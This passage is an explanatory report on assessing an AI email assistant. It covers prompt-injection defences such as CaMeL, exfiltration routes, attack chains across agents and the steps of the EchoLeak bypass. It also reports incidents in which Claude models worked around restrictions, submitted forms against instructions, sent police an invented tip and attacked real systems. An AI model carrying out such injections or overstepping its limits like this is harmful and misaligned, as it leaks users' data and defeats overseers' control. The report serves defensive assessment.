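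The safest order in Dongol's analysis is to withdraw every tool that an injection could use, no later than when the agent first reads untrusted content, and never return it. The attacker then can't use injected calls to learn anything about the private data that the agent's normal work wouldn't already reveal to them. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call, that the model's decision about when to obey doesn't depend on the private data, and that the attacker can't see timing. This order would severely limit an email assistant, which could no longer reply to a message after reading it.

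### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns that let an agent do more than this while still limiting what untrusted text can cause. The table applies them to the email assistant.

| Pattern | How it works | What a hostile email can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, because the model never reads it |
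| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading any mail | Change the content of a planned message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get itself wrongly classified |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools but never sees the mail; another reads the mail but has no tools | Corrupt the text that the second model returns |
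| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then processes the mail | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
| Context-minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence that answer, because this pattern mainly guards against hostile text in the user's request |

The researchers say three of these patterns suit an email assistant: plan-then-execute, dual LLM and code-then-execute. They expect the assistant to lose little usefulness, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on what a stranger's email says. If a salesperson asks the assistant to send the latest price list in reply to a customer, it can plan its actions before it opens the customer's message. The plan would be to search the files, draft a reply and submit it for approval.

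None of the three protects the content of the reply. An instruction hidden in the customer's email could make the assistant add confidential text in characters that don't appear on screen. The employee would approve a message that looks normal, and the server would send exactly what they had approved. The server can prevent this particular attack by removing invisible characters before showing the draft.

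### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute patterns and also tracks where each piece of data came from. For the salesperson's request, the planning model might write this program without seeing the email or the price list:

```
email  = read_email(selected_message)
prices = search_files("latest price list")
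reply  = quarantined_model("Draft a short reply", email.body)
send_email(email.sender, reply, attachment=prices)
```

A conventional program called an interpreter then runs it line by line. At the third line, the quarantined model reads the customer's email. If the email contains an instruction to forward a password file, this model may well follow it, but it has no tools, so it can only return text. The planning model never receives that text, so it can't add a step in response.

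An attacker can still exploit a fixed plan if untrusted text supplies the details. If the salesperson says to send the price list to "the address in this email", an attacker could redirect the file by supplying a different address. To prevent this, CaMeL's interpreter tags every value with what *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as its sources and its permitted readers. The interpreter checks these tags against a policy before each tool call, and blocks the message if the new address doesn't belong to a permitted reader of the price list.

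This works only if the tags are correct. If nobody has marked a folder as confidential, the interpreter has no basis for blocking the assistant from sending its contents. Narisetty and colleagues consider tagging a weak point in every system of this kind they surveyed.

### CaMeL's results and costs

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted injections, while an undefended agent completed 84%. None of the injections that CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, which makes it slower and more expensive to run.

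Later tests found larger losses. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 112 tasks in which a coordinating agent delegates work to four specialists. Protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested ten defences on tasks that require an agent to respond to changing circumstances. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any model. Its attack success rate was also zero, but an assistant that did nothing would get the same result. *AutoDojo* also notes that CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each set of tasks, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure comes from the design.

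Agents that operate a computer through its screen are a particularly hard case, because the planner must prepare for screens it can't see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write every likely branch in advance. The average plan was 213 lines of code, compared with 52 on AgentDojo, and the system kept at most 57% of the performance of the strongest models. An attacker could still influence which branch the agent took, for example with an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. Similarly, a stranger could word an email so that the assistant follows its plan for an urgent complaint instead of its plan for a price enquiry.

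CaMeL's protection can also fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. One agent read the database and a second summarised the result, both without changing their plans. The second agent then included the summary in its request to a third, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents separately. Across the five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and zero with the fix.

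None of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and adaptive attackers have done far better against models that looked safe on fixed tests. A buyer could reasonably question whether CaMeL is worth the loss of usefulness, but its protection against new tool calls doesn't depend on how inventive the attacker is, provided the interpreter works correctly.

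Few researchers have tested these architectures against attackers who adapt to them. Narisetty and colleagues did so with Progent, which checks every tool call against a set of rules. On a small open-weight model, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to defeat Progent did no better, though that attack may have been weak. Progent's rules also come from a language model, so its protection is partly behavioural. Other products with a rule-checking layer may not have a fully structural defence either.

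CaMeL's developers showed that an attacker can sometimes infer private data from whether a step runs or produces an error, even if no message contains the data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python that is still flexible enough to make it hard to prove in advance what a plan will do with the data. *CaMeLoT* is one attempt to check plans before they run.

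### Collecting the evidence

An assessor can start with a data-flow diagram, which shows the product's components and the data that passes between them. They mark where untrusted text enters, where the assistant can reach private data, and where data can leave. For every path that connects all three, the vendor should be able to name the code that stops an unauthorised transfer. The assessor can also compare the diagram with a week of network logs to find destinations the vendor left out.

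The next thing to check is permissions. The buyer can often export a list of what each connected app is allowed to do from its own mail system, without relying on the vendor. If the assistant's account can create drafts but not send them, and a separate approval service holds the permission to send, the claim has strong support. If the assistant's account can send mail itself, the approval step may exist only in the vendor's app, and any flaw there could let the assistant skip it.

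The code or configuration review can then concentrate on whether the server compares the whole message with the approved version, whether it holds mail when the approval service is down, and who can change the rule, including whether the assistant could do so through one of its tools. The assessor should also check that the assistant can't read new mail or web pages by a route that bypasses the monitor, since this is one of the conditions for Dongol's proofs.

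Finally, the assessor assumes the model is hostile and replaces it with a short script that sends tool calls straight to the code that is supposed to block them. *Parallax* (2026) calls this "Assume-Compromise Evaluation".

For the email assistant, the script would try to:

1. send a message with no approval;
2. approve its own message;
3. change the recipient, text or attachment after an employee approves;
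4. use one approval twice;
5. add a hidden recipient, or a mailing list that includes outsiders;
6. send while the approval service is switched off.

The assessor watches an outside mailbox and the network for anything that arrives. They should also send one approved message and confirm that it gets through, because a broken connection would also block every attack.

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) describes a similar test, in which a language model invents tool names and forges permissions to try to get past a gate. The paper argues that because the gate accepts only exact matches, a pass shows that it will block every such attempt, rather than only making that likely. That is right if the code does nothing else. But thousands of attempts could miss a hidden exception, such as a test account that skips the check, so the assessor also needs to read the code.

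### Every way out of the email assistant

To check the approval claim, the assessor has to consider every way the assistant could get information to an outsider, not just the "send" button.

| Route | How an attacker could use it | What the assessor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| New messages, replies and forwards | Send a confidential file | The server rejects anything that differs from the approved message |
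| Scheduled messages | Edit the message after approval | Any edit cancels the approval |
| Forwarding rules and automatic replies | Forward all future mail to an outside address | The assistant can't change mailbox settings |
| Calendar invitations | Put the file's text in an invitation | Invitations to outsiders need the same approval |
| File sharing | Give an outsider access to a folder | The assistant can't share files externally |
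| Images and links in the assistant's answers | Hide data in a web address that the employee's app loads or the employee clicks | The app loads no outside images and blocks links that the assistant has constructed |
| Web searches and page requests | Put data in the address or search terms | The network allows only listed destinations, including for name look-ups |
| Connected apps, such as team chat | Post in a channel that outsiders can read | Each app has its own approval check or no permission to post |

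The first four routes carry mail or something close to it, and the others don't. The vendor's statement could therefore be literally true while an attacker collects passwords through web addresses. Tests of real products have shown data leaving by such routes. One attack on ChatGPT's Mac app sent users' conversations out through an invisible image. A buyer worried about data theft should ask the vendor to make the broader claim that no company information reaches an outsider without approval.

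Even the broader claim has an exception if the vendor rents its model from another company. The assistant sends the text of employees' emails to that company every time it runs, without an employee approving the transfer. The vendor should name the company in the claim as an authorised recipient.

### Harm within the rules

A system can enforce its rules perfectly and still allow harm. The vendor's claim covers only mail that leaves the company, so the assistant can email a colleague without approval. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an injected instruction that makes an assistant ask a co-worker to approve a security-sensitive action. The co-worker may well comply because the request comes from a familiar address.

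Several permitted actions can also add up to a forbidden one. The assistant might copy a confidential paragraph into a draft price list on Monday, and an employee might approve sending the finished list on Friday. Each step follows the rules, so a check that examines each action separately won't detect the problem. The assistant can do harm even without taking any action, for instance if a hostile email makes it summarise a contract wrongly and the employee relies on the summary.

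Formal proofs have the same limitation, because they cover only the property the researcher defined. In Dongol's example, an agent normally tells a stranger whether one guess at a secret is correct. If an injection makes it reveal the entire secret, the agent still meets the definition of security, because a stranger with the right guess could already have told any two secrets apart.

### When the vendor won't share its design

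Vendors may refuse to share diagrams or code because they fear helping attackers or competitors. Competition is a legitimate reason, but the fear of attackers is a weaker one, since a rule that the mail server enforces should hold even if the attacker has read it. If the vendor says its protection depends on secrecy, the claim probably isn't structural.

The vendor can let the buyer's assessor read the relevant code on the vendor's premises, or hire an independent assessor to examine the system and report what they inspected and how they tested it. It could also provide a trial account that accepts tool calls from a script, so the buyer can run the hostile-model test without seeing the code. That test gives the buyer less assurance than a full review, because a script can only try the routes its writer knows about.

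The buyer can also enforce the rule itself. If its own mail server holds every outgoing message from the assistant's account until an employee approves it, the buyer doesn't need to trust the vendor's approval step for ordinary mail. The buyer would still have to use its own permissions and network rules to block other routes, such as file sharing and web requests.

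## Whether the system in use is the one that was assessed

Suppose a red team attacks the email assistant in May and writes a thorough report. If the vendor changes the model in June, that report describes a product that customers no longer use, and the buyer may never hear about the change. Several methods can detect or rule out such a change, but most check only the model, and a vendor can alter much of the product without changing the model.

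### How an assessment goes out of date

In an SC Media webcast, host Joshua Marpet and Demi Ben-Ari of Panorays, which sells software for managing supplier risk, discussed a vendor that passes its annual assessment and adds AI months later in a routine update. Customers treat the update as a new feature of an approved product, so nobody reviews it. The email assistant could be introduced to a company this way, as a new button in a mail program the company approved years ago.

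A change to the standing instructions can matter as much as a change of model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that three times in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with altered instructions. Two incidents were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A check of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) would not have revealed these changes.

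Providers also make mistakes in the software that runs a model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks. It stopped the model from picking its most likely tokens, so some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. Ordinary monitoring is poor at catching such problems because the server still returns an answer every time. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) makes the same point about silent model updates, which don't raise the error rate that engineers usually watch.

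To measure how often hosted models change, Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or a little under one per endpoint per year. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of them. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed none, which suggests that a vendor can reduce the problem by choosing its provider carefully and requesting a fixed model version. Some of the 37 may have been changes of hardware or serving software. When the researchers asked providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

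### Comparing samples of output

A tester with a trusted copy of a model can compare the copy's answers with those of a hosted service. One answer from each isn't enough, because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore compares two batches of answers to test whether both could have come from the same model.

They used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, and collected an average of 10 answers per prompt from each source. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, they counted the positions at which the tokens matched. If *x* and *x′* are answers from the trusted copy, *y* and *y′* are answers from the service, and *k* is the number of matches, the distance between the two sources is

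average *k*(*x*, *x′*) + average *k*(*y*, *y′*) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

When both sources run the same model, answers from different batches match about as often as answers from the same batch, so the distance is close to zero. To learn how large a distance chance alone can produce, the researchers repeated the calculation 1,000 times with both batches drawn from the trusted copy.

The test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a watermarked or quantised model, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Quantising stores a model's weights with fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run. The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 per audit, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Some differed as much as an entirely different model would have. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers tested, and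 all of its endpoints passed. According to the paper, the team shared nothing with any provider before publication.

A provider that wants to hide a substitution can defeat this test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a provider that sent only some requests to a quantised model. When 20% of requests went to that model, the test caught the substitution about 5% of the time, no more often than it would raise a false alarm. Other methods that use only text did no better. Classifiers trained to tell quantised models from the originals were right about half the time, the same as guessing. Asking the model its name doesn't help either, since a provider can instruct it to give a false one. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

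Later tests are much stronger. *API-TAIL* (2026) scores the service's answers with a local copy of the model and detects a 10% substitution from a few hundred requests. Its false-alarm rate stayed within the permitted limit on all 26 honest endpoints. *KBF* (2026) needs no copy of the weights because it compares a reseller's answers with those of the developer's official service, on questions at the limit of the model's knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions the researchers tried and rejected none of the 16 genuine controls. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates from text alone what share of requests goes to another model.

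Resellers deserve this scrutiny. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited three unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Harmfulness scores ranged from slightly below the official model's to nearly twice as high. If the email assistant's vendor ran its injection tests on the official service and then switched to a reseller like these, the results could be worthless. Zhang and colleagues don't extend their findings to the 14 other services they identified, and they note that passing a check once doesn't show that a service will keep using the same model.

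### Watching one service over time

A tester can detect a change by comparing a service with its own past behaviour, without a trusted copy. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" and record the probabilities the service reports for the first token of its answer. These probabilities fluctuate slightly, so the test compares averages. In experiments on small open-weight models, it could detect one step of extra training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

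Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, reported these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that works without them. It searches for prompts on which the model is close to switching between two answers, because a tiny change in the model can then visibly change how often each answer appears. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as alternatives, and the researchers demonstrated it on 131 endpoints.

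The email assistant's vendor could run either test on its model supplier. The buyer usually can't, because it sees only the finished product. The buyer can instead keep a test mailbox with a frozen set of messages and files, send the assistant the same request 100 times each month, and record what it does first. If the assistant first asked a clarifying question in 20 of 100 runs in May and 40 of 100 in June, something has probably changed, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 500 comparisons.

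Changes to the system are easier to detect from its ordinary behaviour than from its attack success rate, because a rise from one successful attack in 100 to three could easily be chance. But the buyer can't tell from a change in ordinary behaviour whether the assistant has become more dangerous or what the vendor changed. A buyer who checks often also needs a strict threshold, because weekly checks at the usual 5% significance level would produce two or three false alarms a year. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses statistics designed for continuous monitoring, which accumulate evidence from one check to the next.

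### Checking answers token by token

A tester who knows the seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices, can work out almost exactly which tokens an honest provider should have produced. Comparing batches of answers does not use this information. Rounding can still cause small differences, which Karvonen and colleagues designed DiFR to tolerate.

Many servers sample by adding a random number to each token's score and choosing the highest total. In the customer-support example, "look up the order" had a score of 2.5, "escalate the case" 1.35 and "deny the request" −1.0. If the seed gives them random numbers of 0.1, 1.3 and 0.4, the totals are 2.6, 2.65 and −0.6, so the agent should escalate. If it looked up the order instead, the gap between the two totals is only 0.05, which rounding might explain, but if it denied the request, the gap is 3.25, which rounding almost certainly can't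 explain. DiFR averages this gap over many tokens, capping it for each token so that a few extreme values don't dominate.

In tests on three open-weight models, more than 98% of an honest provider's tokens exactly matched the tester's. About 300 tokens were enough to detect almost perfectly when a model was stored with 4 bits per weight instead of 16, at least if the two sides used similar hardware. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. On one model, differences between types of chip hid the smallest changes, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

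DiFR requires the model's weights, so an outside buyer can't use it on a closed model such as GPT-6 or Claude. The developer can, and doing so could have caught a fault like Anthropic's sampling bug much sooner. For an open-weight model, a buyer can check answers at temperature zero without knowing the seed, but a dishonest provider could run the right model only at that setting.

A second version of DiFR checks a compressed record of the model's internal values, which the provider sends with each answer. It detects the 4-bit model from two tokens. However, the record shows only that the provider ran the model on the text, not that the model generated it. A provider could write any text and then run the correct model over it to produce a valid record.

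### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation relies on hardware instead of statistics. It uses a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates a program and encrypts its memory so that even the server's operator can't read or alter it. A buyer's software can check what is running there in four steps:

1. When the program loads, the chip computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single byte.
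2. The program creates an encryption key, and the chip signs the hash and the public half of that key with a secret key of its own.
3. The buyer's software checks the signature against the chip manufacturer's certificates and compares the hash with the one it expects.
4. If both are correct, it encrypts its data so that only that program can read it.

The third step depends on knowing which program the expected hash represents. If the program is open source, anyone can in principle build it and calculate the hash. If it is proprietary, the vendor supplies the hash, and a match shows only that the program is the one the vendor named. Imamura points out in *Attestable Audit* (2026) that the buyer then has to trust the vendor about everything the program does.

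*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by attaching a test result to the hash. The developer sends the encrypted model to the trusted environment, and an auditor sends the encrypted test. Neither can see the other's files. The environment runs the test and publishes a signed record of the result and the hashes of the model and the test. When a customer later uses the service, another trusted environment loads the model, checks its hash against the record and stops if the hashes differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the prompt, the model and the audit result.

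If the email assistant's supplier offered this, the buyer could confirm that the model in use was the one testers attacked in May. The prototype was slow because it ran a small Llama model on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on a graphics chip without protection. Newer hardware avoids most of the slowdown. Cai and colleagues ran a similar model on an Nvidia chip with a trusted environment and lost less than 3% of total output with 64 simultaneous requests, and about 15% with one. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes hardware that also encrypts the links between the several chips that large models need.

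Imamura proposes a similar scheme for proprietary software and sketches how it could certify a model's score on a prompt-injection test without revealing the weights. The working prototype scans Python code for security flaws, which is a much simpler task. Imamura also warns that a developer can run many audits and publish only the favourable ones, so the buyer should specify the test in advance.

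An attacker with physical access to the chips can extract their signing keys and use them to forge attestations. Imamura cites an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers extracted the keys with equipment costing less than $1,000. A vendor that hosts its own servers has both the access and a motive to forge attestations, so Imamura recommends that a neutral party, such as a large cloud company, host the machines that issue the certificates.

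Attestation also covers only what the chip measures. The email assistant's vendor could include its standing instructions, filter and tool definitions in the measured program, so that customers would notice if any of them changed. The mail server and search index usually run elsewhere and need their own checks. Attestation doesn't show that the measured program works correctly either. A server with Anthropic's sampling bug could have produced a valid attestation, because the bug was part of the software.

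### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, which fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each answer, the provider supplies a proof that the committed model produced it from the given input. Anyone can check the proof, and a provider that used different weights could not realistically produce a valid one.

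Generating a proof is far too slow for a commercial assistant, although checking one is quick. Karvonen and colleagues cite zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds to prove one forward pass, the computation behind a single token, on a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds to generate a proof for a model about half that size, and that checking the proof took 2.4 seconds. The paper proposes a much faster method that checks values along a path through the network instead of the whole computation, which gives a weaker guarantee.

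Proofs are getting faster. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for certifying how a developer trained a model, takes 41 to 59 seconds to generate a proof that includes one forward pass. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so many machines can share the work. But *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) still described proof generation as the bottleneck in November. For now, a provider could realistically prove only an occasional short answer from a small model.

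### What each method establishes

| Method | What the tester needs | What a good result shows | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing outputs | Answers from a trusted source, or from the same service earlier | No detectable difference on the prompts used | Rare behaviour and later changes |
| DiFR | The model's weights, and the seed above temperature zero | The checked answers fit the claimed model and settings | Unchecked answers, tools and permissions |
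| Remote attestation | Suitable hardware and the provider's cooperation | Programs and weights with particular hashes were running | Anything the chip didn't measure |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The provider's cooperation and a great deal of computing | The committed model produced this output from this input | Tools, permissions and what the product did with the output |

These methods check whether the model in use is the one that was assessed, not whether it is safe. If the red team succeeded in 14 of 40 scenarios in May, proof that the same model is still running means only that it is as vulnerable as it was then.

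### When to reassess

A change to the system rarely invalidates all the evidence about it. If the model changes, the evidence about the mail server's approval rule and the quarterly access reviews still holds, but testers need to measure resistance to prompt injection again. Structural protections such as the approval rule are therefore particularly valuable in a product whose model changes often.

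Ben-Ari recommends reassessing a vendor when something changes as well as on a fixed schedule. For the email assistant, the following events should lead to at least a partial reassessment:

| Event | What the vendor can report | What the customer can detect alone | What to reassess |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model, version or fallback model | Its own choices, and its supplier's if it monitors them | A shift in ordinary behaviour, but not the cause | Resistance to injection, with new attacks |
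| New standing instructions or filter | Every edit | Possibly a shift in behaviour | Resistance to injection |
| New tool or wider permissions | Every addition | New permissions in its own mail system | Routes out of the company, then resistance to injection |
| AI added to an approved product | The release date and the data it uses | A new button, setting or network destination | The feature, as if it were a new product |
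| New supplier, or a supplier's new supplier | The companies it deals with, and others if they tell it | Very little | Data handling, deletion and the new company's audit report |
| Changed approval or access rules | Every change | An unapproved test message that gets through | The structural claims |
| New use by the customer | Usually nothing | Everything | The possible damage and the routes to it |
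| New kind of attack | Whether it has tested for it | Whether the attack works on a test mailbox | Resistance to injection, even if the product is unchanged |

The vendor can report most of these changes far more reliably than the customer can detect them, so the contract should require the vendor to give notice of them. The exception is a change that the model's supplier makes without telling the vendor. If the supplier's endpoint reports token probabilities, the vendor can monitor it for such changes for a few dollars a year or less, and the customer can reasonably ask to see the results.

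A vendor that edits its instructions every week can't commission a new red-team exercise each time. It can rerun a stored set of attacks after every edit, which takes little effort and catches obvious regressions. It can then reserve new adaptive attacks for changes to the model, tools or routes.

The customer also has to track changes in how it uses the system. If it approved the assistant for a salesperson's mailbox and later connects the assistant to the finance director's, no vendor notice or attestation will cover the change, because the product is the same.

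## What incidents and live monitoring reveal

Incidents show how similar products have failed in use, and live monitoring can show whether the email assistant is failing now. Of five particularly relevant incidents from 2025 and 2026, three came from ordinary software errors or stolen credentials, one from models' behaviour, and one from both a model's behaviour and ordinary errors. In at least three of the five, the vendor held a certificate or audit report while the weakness existed, but that document gave buyers no warning.

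### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and files, so it closely resembles the email assistant. In January 2025 the security company Aim Labs told Microsoft that a stranger could steal company data through Copilot by sending an employee a single email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack got past three safeguards:

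1. The email read like an ordinary business request, so Microsoft's injection filter let it through.
2. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email, followed its instructions and put confidential data into a web address in its answer. Microsoft had a filter for outside links, but it didn't recognise this link format.
3. The address was that of an image, which the employee's app loaded automatically. The app accepted images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch content from anywhere, and it passed the data to the attacker.

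The employee didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May, Aim Labs published it in June, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that attackers had used it.

Microsoft announced on 25 March, between the private report and the fix, that Copilot had earned an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate (Bell (2025), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*). The certificate is compatible with an unfixed flaw because it covers risk management, which includes fixing reported flaws. But a buyer who checked the certificate in April would have learned nothing about an open route for stealing its data, and Microsoft could hardly have publicised the route before closing it.

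### Claude's actions on real websites

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on outside websites during evaluations and internal use, with no attacker involved. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. For example, Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's analysis tool, found a flaw in the server and used it to run its own commands.

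In another case, evaluators told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. On 18 July the same model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* quotes the police calling the delay "unacceptable".

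Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than four it had disclosed in July and September, in which models attacked real companies' systems during hacking exercises. The evaluators had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that neither Anthropic nor the outside company that built the exercises knew this until additional monitoring revealed it.

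Anthropic writes that the system cards accompanying its models had described milder forms of the behaviour in the four attacks, but that its audits before release gave no warning of anything this severe. It had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real and could not be solved within the permitted systems.

### Stolen tokens, a malicious package and a missed folder

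In August 2025 thieves copied data from companies that used Drift, an AI chatbot sold by Salesloft, without needing to trick the chatbot. McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* explains that they had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June and stole access tokens, the digital keys that let Drift use customers' other software without a password. Between 8 and 18 August they used the tokens to export records from customers' Salesforce sales databases. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*.

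Krebs on Security (2025) reports that in its first notice, on 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but didn't mention the token theft. Google issued its warning six days later. Accounts of the theft don't make clear which audit reports Salesloft held.

The stolen tokens also gave access to a small number of mailboxes connected to Drift's email feature, according to the security company Wiz. The email assistant's vendor probably holds similar tokens for all its customers' mailboxes. A thief who took them could read the mail directly, and neither the model's resistance to injection nor the approval step for outgoing messages would stop this.

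LiteLLM is a software package that developers use to connect their products to many language models. On 24 March 2026 an attacker uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. These versions collected passwords and access keys from any machine that ran them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the suspected cause was a compromise of Trivy, a tool the company used to scan its software for security problems. A questionnaire or audit would normally count such scanning in a vendor's favour.

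LiteLLM's website said it had SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certification. TechInformed cites a report that Delve had handled that certification work. Delve has been accused of selling fake audits, which it denies. The case therefore can't show how much a sound SOC 2 examination would have helped. LiteLLM has since sought recertification with a different compliance company and offers an updated SOC 2 Type 2 report.

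The last incident was a coding error. Microsoft lets companies label emails as confidential and stop Copilot Chat from processing them, but in early 2026 Copilot Chat processed such emails anyway if they were in the Sent Items or Drafts folder. Customers first reported this on 21 January, and Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Copilot kept its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which an auditor renewed in March with no non-conformities. Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit* points out that the certificate doesn't cover the state of any customer's content or permissions.

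### Evidence that could have exposed each weakness

| Incident | Kind of failure | Documents held | Evidence that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Model behaviour and ordinary filters | ISO/IEC 42001, announced before the fix | Adaptive attacks on the filter, and a test of every way out |
| Claude on real websites | Model behaviour | System cards | Tasks that the model can't finish within its instructions |
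| Drift | Stolen credentials | Not established | A review of how Salesloft stored tokens and what they could open |
| LiteLLM | Probably stolen credentials | SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 | A review of who could publish a release, and how |
| Labelled emails | Coding error | ISO/IEC 42001 | One labelled email in each folder |

Ordinary security failures outnumber failures of model behaviour in this sample, and they did most of the known harm. Red-teaming the models wouldn't have prevented the Drift or LiteLLM thefts, because the attackers never used a model. A buyer who spends the whole security budget on prompt injection could easily miss that a vendor stores its customers' tokens insecurely.

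In the LiteLLM case, it would have been useful to ask vendors whether their products installed software updates automatically. Products that automatically installed the latest version during the attack picked up the malicious release, but LiteLLM's official server image didn't because it specified the exact version of each component. The email assistant's vendor can answer this question in a questionnaire and show the buyer the file that lists the versions.

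A claim that Copilot sent no email without approval would have stayed true during the EchoLeak attack, because Copilot couldn't send email on its own. A reviewer had good reason to check whether data could leak through images, because attacks of this type had already worked against a dozen products (Willison, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*).

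### Limits of the cases

These five cases don't show how often each kind of failure occurs, because they were chosen for variety from incidents that became public. Theft from hundreds of companies is hard to hide, but a successful prompt injection may leave only one odd answer in one employee's chat, and the EchoLeak email included an instruction telling Copilot not to mention the email. Public cases therefore probably underrepresent failures of model behaviour.

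They also depend on who looks for incidents and who publishes them. Anthropic's models appear in this sample partly because Anthropic searched its records and reported what it found. A developer that never searched would have nothing to report and might look safer.

Even published accounts omit important facts or disagree about them. TechInformed found that public copies of Microsoft's incident notices don't disclose when the labelling error began or how many customers and emails it affected. LiteLLM says the malicious versions were on PyPI for about 40 minutes, while NHS England Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* gives times three hours apart.

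Hindsight makes the right test look more obvious than it was. An assessor clearly should have tried Microsoft's image service, but beforehand it was just one entry on a list of approved sites. The labelling error is a fairer example of a problem that an assessor could have been expected to test for, because an auditor would normally test a rule about folders in more than one folder.

Finally, the cases include no comparable products that didn't fail. If 90% of vendors held a certificate and had half the breach risk of the others, about 82% of breached vendors would still be certified. Finding certificates at breached vendors therefore shows that certified products can fail, but it is weak evidence that certificates don't reduce risk.

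### Logs the customer can export

A buyer can collect evidence from its own use of the assistant instead of waiting for an incident to become public. The most basic source is a log, which should record what the assistant read, the tools it called, its answer, any approvals and the model version for each request. A list of tool calls alone would not have revealed EchoLeak, where the data left through an image in the answer.

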